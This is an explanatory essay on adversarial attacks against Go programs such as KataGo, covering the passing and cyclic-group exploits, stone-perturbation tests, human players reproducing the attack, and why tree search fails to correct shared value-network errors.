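An ordinary tree search is badly suited to setting traps because it uses the searcher's own network to predict the opponent's replies. Suppose one reply refutes a trap, giving the adversary −1, and every other reply gives it +1. If the search finds the refutation, it will predict that the opponent plays it and will value the trap at close to −1. But if the victim's policy plays the refutation only 2% of the time, the trap's average value against this victim is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

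The adversarial search chooses moves by the usual formula on the adversary's turns and samples them from the victim's policy network on the victim's turns. When it averages values, it leaves out the adversary network's estimates for positions where the victim is to move, presumably because the adversary has not trained on such positions.

Sampling in this way accurately models a victim that plays without search, apart from some averaging over rotated boards, but it underestimates a victim that searches. Another version runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so it soon becomes impractical.

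The adversary's network started from random weights, which encouraged it to explore unusual play. A random network would lose almost every game to a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues trained it against a curriculum of KataGo's published networks. For the first attack, they used six networks, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and moved to the next once the adversary won more than half its games. None of these victims used search. The adversary's network was small and needed about one forty-eighth as much computation per position as the strongest victim's.

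Training KataGo for longer or giving it more search would also produce a program that beats the original. Wang and colleagues would not call that an attack, because the new program might simply play better Go. They therefore track how much compute the adversary uses and look for a non-transitive cycle, such as the one in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary.

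### The passing exploit

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. The adversary was trained for 20.4 processor-days, an estimated 0.13% of the processor time used to train KataGo, and on about 92,000 games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

The adversary wins by leading KataGo into the kind of position described earlier, where KataGo passes while the adversary's dead stones are still on the board. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three.

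After its last move in each of these games, KataGo's value head estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. The network also predicted that KataGo would win by an average of 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. Passing would have been reasonable with such a lead, but the value estimate cannot have caused the pass directly, because KataGo without search takes its moves from the policy head. The policy and value heads share most of their network, and both were wrong about the same positions.

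Wang and colleagues suspect that the estimates were so wrong because these games are unlike KataGo's self-play. Their adversary's value head supports this, since it predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the games and the adversary won 98.8%. A small network can therefore learn to evaluate such positions when it trains on them, so this error looks different from the failures on Nim. But the adversary's network only had to learn what happens against one victim, and it may not have learned when passing is safe in general.

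The exploit was also fairly specific to the network that the adversary trained against. As the adversary specialised in beating the latest KataGo network, its win rate against the first network in the curriculum fell to around 22%. Yet without search, that older network lost every game even to a program that placed stones at random. In the robot game, by contrast, a blocker that moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour was not enough to defeat the runner.

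The 99.9% win rate was against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player or a weak professional, so it does not show that a superhuman program is exploitable. The adversary's win rate fell to 15.3% when KataGo used only 8 visits per move. With the search that models the victim fully, which takes more compute, the adversary won 87.8% of games against 8 visits but only 8% against 16, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. Search probably catches this error easily because two passes end the game, and the search then gets the true result from the rules instead of an estimate.

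### Adding stones to a position

An adversary that plays by the rules has to lead its victim into a position that the victim misjudges. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead added one or two stones to positions from game records. The added stones had to be meaningless, so that a sensible player would choose equally good moves with or without them. They counted an altered position as an adversarial example if a program played well in the original position but badly in the altered one.

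Lan and colleagues used a strong Go program, running 800 simulations per move, to check that a stone was meaningless. Placing the stone instead of passing could change the program's estimated chance of winning by no more than a small threshold. They also placed stones only inside one player's territory, where people can more easily see that an extra stone makes no difference.

The examiner might make the same mistake as the program under test, so it received the best move from the original position as a hint. If V(s′) is the examiner's estimate for the altered position s′, and V(s″) is its estimate for the opponent after the hinted move, the corrected estimate is

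max(V(s′), 1 − V(s″))

For example, the examiner might overlook the best move and estimate the player's chance of winning at 40%. If it then estimates the opponent's chance at 10% after the hinted move, the corrected estimate for the player is 90%.

With two added stones, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks without search. It also made KataGo with 50 simulations choose a losing move in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games that Lan and colleagues tested. In one game, KataGo had correctly planned to capture a group of white stones, but with the two stones added it saved four of its own stones instead. Amateur players reviewed examples and agreed in 90% of them that the program's move was obviously inferior. Their review matters because the examiner's judgements are themselves learned estimates.

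Wang and colleagues criticise these positions as unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, so the altered input implies that KataGo has just played a seemingly poor move. They add that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could win more easily, for example by making it resign.

The study does not show that an opponent could steer KataGo into these positions, so the criticism is correct on that point. But Lan and colleagues asked whether Go programs play sensibly from any legal position, as people can, and they found serious errors within two stones of ordinary positions. The results don't show how much of each error comes from the extra stones and how much from the strange record of recent moves.

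### The objection about scoring

Lan and colleagues also dispute the passing exploit. They argue that players normally apply Tromp-Taylor scoring only after capturing all dead stones, and that KataGo would have won these games by any realistic judgement.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. They used the softened version of Tromp-Taylor from KataGo's self-play, and the network receives the rules as part of its input. They also turned off the optional features that make KataGo pass more like a human. KataGo trained on many sets of rules, and Wu estimated that this exact set made up only a few per cent of the data, or perhaps 10% to 20% including close variants. No other set was more common, though, and all of them score the board automatically. Under area scoring, KataGo could have captured the dead stones without losing points for playing in its own territory.

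The reply is convincing that the value network was wrong, since the network's estimate of the result under those rules was almost the opposite of the truth. But Lan and colleagues have a point about how much the error matters, because it concerns when to pass and is little evidence of whether KataGo can judge a fight between groups of stones.

A simple restriction also removes the exploit. Wang and colleagues let KataGo pass only when it had no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The modified program was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

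This restriction created another weakness. In a position called seki, opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Passing is often the right choice, but the modified KataGo has to play. In one example, the original program passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the modified one plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, although it could not beat the original KataGo.

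Wang and colleagues also trained an adversary from random weights against the modified program. It wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones, so the objection about scoring does not apply to it. It also beats the original program, even when that program searches deeply.

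## The cyclic-group exploit against KataGo

After the restriction on passing removed the first exploit, Wang and colleagues repeated their attack on the patched program. They trained the new adversary against an early, small KataGo network and progressed to the strongest one. They then increased that network's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The finished adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and all 1,000 against the original playing without search. Its training took about 2,223 processor-days, or 14% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo, but only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. Each game took more compute on average because the victims late in the curriculum searched deeply on every move. A version saved when training had used 7.6% as much compute as KataGo's won 94% of its games against the patched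 program searching with 4,096 visits.

The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows six sample games without search, which the adversary won by 106.5 to 137.5 points. Margins this large come from capturing one very large group.

### How the adversary captures a ring

A group of stones is usually safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but cannot fill either first, because a stone there would have no liberties. A group without two eyes has to connect to a safe group or capture some of the stones around it.

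In the exploit, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, and more of the adversary's stones surround the ring. The inner stones look dead because they are cut off. But if the ring lacks two eyes and cannot break out, the adversary can capture it by filling its liberties, which also frees the inner stones.

Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur player and a co-author of the paper, analysed a typical game in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opens so poorly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also expect to win. At move 20 the adversary starts building a small block of white stones that looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it plays close to the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect this helps later, because KataGo is so strong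 in the centre that it leaves many of the adversary's moves there unanswered.

At move 74 the adversary begins to use its apparently dead stones in an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounds the black stones in the top left, while KataGo joins them into a ring. Until move 189 KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for a few months might find such a move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the adversary's move 189 makes the capture unavoidable. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot recover.

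Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In every game, it had built a ring or a ring missing one stone. In four games, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it. Some of these mistakes happened because the adversary's search models a KataGo that does not search, so it wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, though mostly with moves that a player with a large lead might make anyway.

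### How the strategy developed

Early in training, the adversary beat weak networks by capturing groups in various ways, with no consistent strategy that Wang and colleagues could recognise. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building one large group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could have captured. KataGo often lost by filling one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group. Most of these groups were not rings, and the method almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on rings. KataGo without search therefore misjudges other large groups too, but rings are the ones the adversary learned to exploit even against search.

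As the adversary turned to large groups, its win rate against the earliest network in the curriculum fell. Wang and colleagues doubt that this weak network judged the groups any better. The network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

### The adversary against people

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The researchers also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

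A player this weak cannot be beating KataGo through general skill, so its wins must depend on an error specific to KataGo and similar programs. The error is not trivial to exploit, however. Wang and colleagues tried several fixed strategies against the patched KataGo, including random moves, moves along the edge and mirroring KataGo's moves, and won hardly any games.

The comparison with people is imperfect because the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues expect a better model of those opponents would not have helped the adversary much, since it already does poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

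### KataGo's forecasts during a game

For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99%. It then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games the estimate swings back and forth before it collapses. In one game, the large swings came between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

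Wang and colleagues measured the error of these forecasts with cross-entropy, the loss that Wu uses to train KataGo's value head. They compared games against the adversary to ordinary self-play, with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move. In the games KataGo lost, the average cross-entropy stayed above the self-play level for most of the game and came close to it only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

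KataGo can have a high loss without misjudging every position. In the game Pelrine analysed, Black was winning with correct play until move 189, so a high estimate at move 150 was a reasonable judgement of the position, although it was wrong as a forecast of what KataGo would do next. After move 189, a high estimate was wrong both as a judgement and as a forecast.

Self-play rarely corrects this error, because an opponent with the same network also rates the ring as safe and so has little reason to surround it.

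### Positions that differ by one or two stones

These games are unusual in many ways besides the ring, so the forecasts alone do not show that the ring causes the error. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of almost identical positions, one with a complete ring and one in which they had broken the ring by moving a stone or changing the colour of one or two. The best move and the safety of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by at most one point, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two versions very differently.

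The researchers then looked for where in the network the difference appears. Each layer produces a set of channels, which are grids with one number for each point on the board. The two versions gave fairly similar numbers at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when they gave one position to the original network and to a later one that KataGo's developers had trained on ring positions.

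Two further comparisons support the link with rings. Moving a stone had no unusual effect on these channels when the ring was already broken in both positions. The difference was fainter when the ring was complete but the group was safe for other reasons.

These channels in layer 26 may only pass on an earlier error, because the original and retrained networks began to diverge in earlier layers, most clearly from about layer 21. The evidence also comes from only a few positions, and Wang and colleagues did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement would change. They suggest such interventions as a next step.

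### Wu's conjecture

Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in an online discussion of the attack. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer computes its output at a point from that point and its immediate neighbours. KataGo also has some layers that summarise the whole board, but information about a distant part of a group travels mainly from neighbour to neighbour, one layer at a time.

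Wu thinks the network may learn to count liberties by passing totals along a group. At each stone, it would add that stone's liberties to the total from the neighbour on one side and pass the result to the neighbour on the other side. In a row of five stones with one liberty each, the total at the far end would reach 5 and stay there, however many layers follow. The method also works for branching groups, as long as no branch loops back.

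In a ring, the totals keep growing because the count never reaches an end of the group. If a ring of 12 stones has 6 liberties, every stone has a total of 6 after 12 layers, 12 after 24 layers and 18 after 36. A group that the opponent could capture by filling six points would look extremely safe. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which takes more of its capacity.

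Self-play provides little training pressure to learn the harder method. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He recalls that a notable case arises in top professional play only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and the network can recognise them within a few layers.

Another participant objected that KataGo handles simpler problems in which a surrounded group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his view, because the errors appear only when a large ring is present. In his tests, breaking the ring removed the error even when the inner group stayed surrounded. Whether the ring's liberties were mostly inside or outside made no difference.

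Wu says he is more than 70% confident that convolution combined with scarce data is the main reason for the error, even if the details of his explanation are wrong. His tests are good evidence that the ring matters, but they do not show that the network counts liberties twice. KataGo already receives some liberty counts as input, so any double counting would have to distort a judgement that goes beyond those counts.

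Convolution is now the weaker part of the conjecture. Wu said at the time that he did not know whether a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, would do better. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a transformer-based Go program is also vulnerable, and suggests self-play as the more likely cause. The vulnerability therefore does not require a convolutional network, though double counting could still explain KataGo's errors.

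### Other programs and human attackers

To test whether only KataGo had the weakness, Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, without retraining it, against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and carried out the attack himself, without computer help during play. His results are in *Human games*, the researchers' collection of game records.

| Attacker | Opponent | Games won |
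|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Leela Zero, up to 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 (6.1%) |
| Adversary | ELF OpenGo, 80,000 visits | 5 of 142 (3.5%) |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | 6 of 9 |
| Pelrine | JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot | 14 of 15 |

The adversary's win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search used KataGo's network to predict their moves. Wu gave ring positions to both programs and to MiniGo, another AlphaZero-style program, and found that all three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. He attributes the adversary's higher win rate against KataGo mostly to its having been trained specifically against KataGo.

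JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, and its operators had no connection with the researchers. In the one game Pelrine lost to it, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

Pelrine's plan is to set up an inner group, let the program surround it, surround the program's ring in turn, and secure the capture before the program starts to defend. He must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had placed the inner group by move 36. At move 95 he created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

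He then gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and finally nine stones, which the weaker player places on the board before play starts, and won each time. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine stones would beat any opponent almost every time. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many gaps at move 141, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones. It did neither, lost the group and resigned.

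These results come from one expert who knew the weakness well, and the handicap wins are individual games, but other players have since reproduced the attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the vulnerable programs, along with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the target program if a similar one is available to study.

Go programs had known weaknesses before the ring exploit. One is the ladder, a long chain of forced moves that runs diagonally across the board and can depend on a single distant stone. Another is Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, an opening sequence with many complicated variations. KataGo's developers dealt with ladders by adding a separate calculation to the network's input, and with the Flying Dagger by adding many of its variations to the training. Wang and colleagues consider the ring exploit more serious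 because it beats top programs consistently, even when they search deeply, and does not depend on an exact sequence of moves.

### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2-1 with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times (2026) describes it as the first official series win by a human over KataGo under the competition's conditions. Shin won by playing ordinary Go and received handicap stones, whereas Pelrine had given them to KataGo.

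Two stones are worth about 18 points. Before the match, Shin said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead.

In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo's second move was unusual, and Shin had not prepared for it. He guessed that it lost KataGo about a point, but he said it made a month of preparation useless. Shin later lost a fight at the bottom of the board and resigned after 245 moves.

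Shin won the second game by 4.5 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he played more than 50 moves of a complex opening sequence without an error, which settled a quarter of the board. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) identifies the sequence as the Flying Dagger in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin then cut White's large central group in two and came out ahead in the fight that followed.

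Shin Jin-seo won the third game by 11.5 points. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95% in that game. It had briefly exceeded 99% in the first game, which he lost. A position that gives one strong program a 99% chance of beating another may not give a person the same chance against a program.

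The conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours per game plus 30 seconds for each move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. In *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that the organisers had also turned down some of KataGo's handicap features. These features come from training games between copies with unequal amounts of search, and they favour aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. Turning them down makes KataGo less likely to create complications that would trouble a human.

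Morse also estimated that FineArt, another top program, wins around 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals. With a 10% chance in each game, Shin would have had about a 3% chance of winning at least two of the three. His chance in each game was probably higher, given his strength, his months of preparation and the longer time limits. Shin said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

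Comparing Shin's result with Pelrine's cannot show how many stones the ring exploit is worth, because the two men faced different networks with different settings. By July 2026, KataGo's developers had been adding ring positions to its training for more than three years, so Pelrine's method might not have worked in Shin's match.

### Does "superhuman" still fit?

Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move. With 512 visits, they estimate its Elo rating at about 4,500. The top human player was rated 3,845 at the time. Under the Elo system, this 655-point gap implies that KataGo would win about 98% of games against that player.

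These Elo estimates assume that strength is transitive, but KataGo beats human amateurs, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. No single rating for each player can predict all three results. Elo still describes how KataGo does against people who play ordinary Go, since the estimate starts from games between professionals and a program.

In the discussion where Wu set out his conjecture, the original poster argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs. A critic called this misleading because people had learned the winning strategy from a program trained with up to 14% of KataGo's compute. The original poster replied that this was like using a computer to study an opponent's chess games before a match, which nobody thinks makes the win less real.

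The comparison with chess is fair for Pelrine's games because he won with a general plan that he had to adapt to each position, not with a memorised list of moves. His wins show that a person who knows about one error can beat KataGo, not that people in general play better Go than it does. Before the adversary revealed the error, no one had consistently exploited it, despite years of play by professionals and enthusiasts.

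KataGo is therefore superhuman in the sense that it beats the best players in even games of ordinary Go. Shin's match does not contradict this, although some analysts had thought he might need six stones. The versions that Pelrine played were not superhuman in the stronger sense that no human could beat them.

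## What tree search does with a wrong value estimate

KataGo has two known exploits, and search protects it far better from the passing exploit than from the cyclic one. The passing exploit stops working when KataGo uses 32 visits per move, while the cyclic exploit still wins most games at 10 million visits per move. Whether search corrects a wrong value estimate depends on how it divides visits among moves and what it finds at the end of each line of play.

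### The selection rule

The search follows the same selection rule in match games as in self-play, taking the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P its prior, n its visit count and N the total visits to all moves from the same position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it favours moves that are bad for the program.

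The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely visited. Each visit to a move raises n and shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves raise N and slowly increase it. The bonus is proportional to P, so a move with a prior of 0.01 starts with a tenth of the bonus of one with a prior of 0.1.

The program includes the value of each new position in the average value, Q, of every move that led to it, with the same weight as earlier values. After the last simulation, it chooses its move by the number of visits, not by Q.

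A move's average value falls slowly after the search discovers that the move is bad. Suppose a move has an average of 0.95 after 1,000 visits, on a scale from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search then finds a reply that wins for the opponent. Even if every later visit returns 0, the average needs 900 more visits to fall to 0.5.

Programs differ in the default value they give an untried move. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaZero as starting each move at 0, an even game on its scale from −1 to 1. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo starts from the average value of the current position and subtracts β × √S, where β is a constant and S is the total prior of the moves already tried.

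### Errors that search removes or selects

Suppose ten moves are each worth 0.6, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is about 0.75 on average, so choosing by the network alone overstates the position's value. Search then evaluates many positions beyond the chosen move. If the errors in those evaluations are also independent, the average of 100 evaluations has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.01.

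Search can also remove a large error if it extends past the point where the error matters. Suppose the network overrates a group that the opponent can capture in three moves. Once the group is off the board, the network will probably evaluate the position correctly. In the passing exploit, two passes end the game, so the search can use the exact result instead of the network's estimate.

Averaging does not help when the evaluations of all the positions after a move share the same error. KataGo's ring stays on the board until the adversary captures it, so every evaluation before the capture can contain the same mistake. Averaging five reward models that all overrate long answers fails for the same reason.

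The selection rule then compounds the error, because a search choosing between a correctly judged even position and an overrated ring sends most visits to the ring, which has the higher Q. The search therefore selects for the error, as best-of-n sampling does with a faulty reward model. The search also takes the opponent's priors from the same network, which probably gives low priors to attacks on a group it rates as safe.

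### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A program must defend a group, and the defensive move has a prior of 0.001 and a default value of 0.5. Nearly all the remaining prior is on a move elsewhere, which loses but which the network values at 0.95. With c = 1.5, the search first tries the defensive move when

0.5 + 1.5 × 0.001 × √N > 0.95

This requires √N to exceed 300, so the first visit comes after roughly 90,000 visits to the losing move. An AlphaZero search of 800 simulations ends long before that.

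If the first visit shows that the defensive move wins, with a value of 1, almost every later visit goes to that move, but it needs about 90,000 more visits to overtake the losing move. The program therefore needs about 180,000 visits in total before it plays the right move.

If the benefit of defending only becomes visible several moves later, the first visit may return 0.5 again. That visit halves the defensive move's bonus for any given N, so the second visit comes when N is about 360,000. Visit k comes when N is about 90,000 × k², so the tenth comes at about 9 million.

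These figures depend heavily on the prior and the default value. With a prior of 0.01, the search first tries the move after about 1,100 visits. If the prior is unchanged but the default value follows KataGo's rule for untried moves with β = 0.2, the default is about 0.75 and the search first tries the move after about 20,000 visits.

The search could also reach positions that show the favoured move loses. That move's average value would then fall, and the defensive move would get its first visit sooner. But to reach those positions, the search has to visit the opponent's capturing moves, whose priors may be just as low.

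### A losing pass in AlphaZero

In an appendix to another version of their paper on approximate best response, Timbers and colleagues explain how the adversary beats AlphaZero at Go. The adversary avoids passing until the board is almost full. AlphaZero then passes, the adversary passes too, and AlphaZero loses a game its value network had predicted it would win. As with the passing exploit against KataGo, human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win.

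The policy gave passing a very low prior, so passing entered the search tree only near the end of the game. The value network then rated it at 1.0, a certain win. Here the losing move had the low prior, which delayed the search that could have exposed the mistake. With more search, the average value of passing fell, to 0.23 in one case, but by then passing had so many visits that AlphaZero played it anyway.

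Timbers and colleagues do not give the averages for the other moves. The selection rule stops visiting a move once its average falls well below those of the alternatives, so the other moves probably had low averages too. Their best guess about the cause is that AlphaZero encountered such boards only at the very start of self-play and later forgot that passing there loses.

### AlphaGo's mistake against Lee Sedol

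AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program before AlphaZero, made a similar mistake against a human playing ordinary Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one, losing only the fourth. According to DeepMind's log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), AlphaGo held a strong position in that game until Lee played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

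Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the value network's output was "around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87" (quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer*, 2016).

Move 78 may not have been the winning move it seemed. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player who had commented on the match, reviewed the game and was convinced that the move did not work. If he was right, AlphaGo could still have kept its advantage, and its high estimate was reasonable until it replied. After that reply, the estimate was too high for several moves.

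AlphaGo searched again on each of its turns between moves 79 and 87. Either these searches missed the damaging line or they gave it too few visits to matter. Hassabis's figures do not show which, and Garlock reports that the DeepMind team was still trying to understand the mistake the next day. AlphaGo's error was much smaller than KataGo's in the ring games, where KataGo's estimate stays above 99%.

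### When policy and value disagree

AlphaZero's training loss has separate terms for the policy and the value, but it doesn't require the two outputs to be consistent. The policy can favour a winning move while the value network rates the position as lost. Grupen and colleagues looked for such contradictions in noughts and crosses, where they could check every legal position.

With search, the program soon played perfectly, but its value network was still badly wrong in some positions, mostly ones it had rarely or never visited in training. Values range from −1 to 1, so the largest possible squared error is 4, when the network is fully confident in the wrong winner. By the paper's figures, the squared error exceeded 3 in about 4% of positions. In some of these, the policy still chose the winning move.

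Search hides wrong value estimates in a small game. If the policy gives a winning move a high prior, a simulation soon reaches the end of the game and gets the exact result. The program then has a perfect match record, so a developer who looks only at results has no reason to suspect the value network.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which covers the same research, goes further and calls search a "crutch" that leads the networks to generalise poorly. The experiments show that search hides the errors, but they don't show that it causes them. A lack of training data is a better explanation, since a version of the program that started its games from random positions made no errors above 3.

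That version still had a high disagreement score, so an accurate value network does not guarantee agreement. The score is high partly because of how Grupen and colleagues calculate it. They turn the values after each move into probabilities proportional to e^v, then measure the KL divergence between the program's policy and these probabilities. If one of seven moves wins, the other six lose, and the policy and values are both perfect, the policy gives the winning move a probability of 1, but the converted values give it only 0.55, so the score is 0.59 instead of zero.

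In two larger games, Grupen and colleagues looked for errors by making the program play its lowest-rated move on every turn. After 100,000 games against itself in each, they found 10,241 badly judged endgame positions in noughts and crosses on a 4 by 4 board and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average squared errors were 2.63 and 2.36. The researchers kept only positions with an error above 1, so these averages do not show how common errors are. But playing badly is enough to lead the program to many positions that it misjudges.

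A modified training method reduced the average errors on these positions to 1.20 and 1.29. It sometimes chose moves using the value network alone, and it added rotated or mirrored positions on which the network contradicted itself. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of positions, because they were chosen for the first network's mistakes and another network trained in the ordinary way might also do better on them. In the 4 by 4 game, however, three separately trained networks had high errors.

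Grupen and colleagues suspect that these faults explain the exploits against Go programs, but they did not test any of those exploits. Search can also correct an error more easily when policy and value disagree, because one of the two is right. Leela Chess Zero's search overrode its policy in this way in the endgame that imitated Nim. In KataGo's passing games, both outputs were wrong, so a check for disagreement might have found nothing.

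### The argument that search converges

Some people argue that errors in the value network do not matter in the end, because a long enough search replaces its estimates with the true results. They reason that if the search stops visiting a move, n stays fixed while N keeps growing, so the bonus in the selection rule grows without limit. Every move with a prior above zero therefore eventually gets another visit, and the search keeps adding positions until it has reached every possible end of the game.

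When the search reaches the end of a game, the rules give an exact result. In the positions just before the end, the search finds which moves win and gives them a growing share of its visits. A move that is worse than the best one by a gap of Δ receives only about cP√N/Δ visits. With c = 1.5, P = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, that is about 75 of 10,000 visits, or 750 of a million. The position's average value therefore approaches the value of its best move. The same reasoning then applies one move earlier, and so on back to the current position. The network's original estimate of each position counts only once in an average over more and more visits, so its influence shrinks towards zero.

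Wang and colleagues accept that an infinite search would never make a mistake. Their experiments show how much of this protection KataGo gets from searches that a computer can run.

### Win rates against deeper search

The cyclic adversary used 600 visits per move in each of these matches. The defended version of KataGo has the restriction on passing.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
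|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Undefended | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Search clearly helps, since the adversary's win rate against the undefended version falls from 97.3% to 82% or less. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, with 95% intervals of about 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%, so the difference between their win rates could be due to chance. KataGo also used more parallel search threads at 10 million visits (1,024) than at a million (10), which tends to weaken play at a given number of visits.

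KataGo lost most of its games against the adversary even with ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits and gained nothing from searching further.

These win rates do not directly show that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more deeply.

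To separate these effects, Pelrine chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each position was the last from which KataGo could still have won with correct play. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. These games were against an older adversary, whose training had included only searches of up to 256 visits.

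Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits in each. It still chose a losing move in all five, so a thousand times more search can leave the mistake in place. The test does not show how often a billion visits would be enough, because they selected positions where a deep search had already failed.

### Why the guarantee does not help in practice

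Under the convergence argument, search eventually finds the right move, but there is no useful limit on how long this takes. In the worked example, the search first tried one neglected move after about 90,000 visits. Suppose the program must play two such moves in a row, each with a prior of 0.001 and an estimated value 0.45 below that of the favoured move. The search must visit the position after the first move about 90,000 times before it tries the second. The first move gets its kth visit after about 90,000 × k² visits in total, so the search first tries the second move after about 90,000³, or 7 × 10^14, visits. A third such move would raise the total to about 5 × 10^34.

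*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) proves that the number of visits AlphaZero's search needs to find the best ending can grow double-exponentially with the length of the game. In its one-player example, the player can stop or continue at each of D steps. With D = 10, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.9, stopping a step later gives 0.8, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end gives 1. The early results therefore all make continuing look like a mistake. For scale, 2^(2^D) is about 4 billion at D = 5 and about 2 × 10^19 at D = 6, although the proven bound grows somewhat more slowly.

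*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* finds the same problem in UCT, an older selection rule. UCT is guaranteed to spend very few visits on inferior moves in the long run, but the delay before this begins can be even longer than double-exponential.

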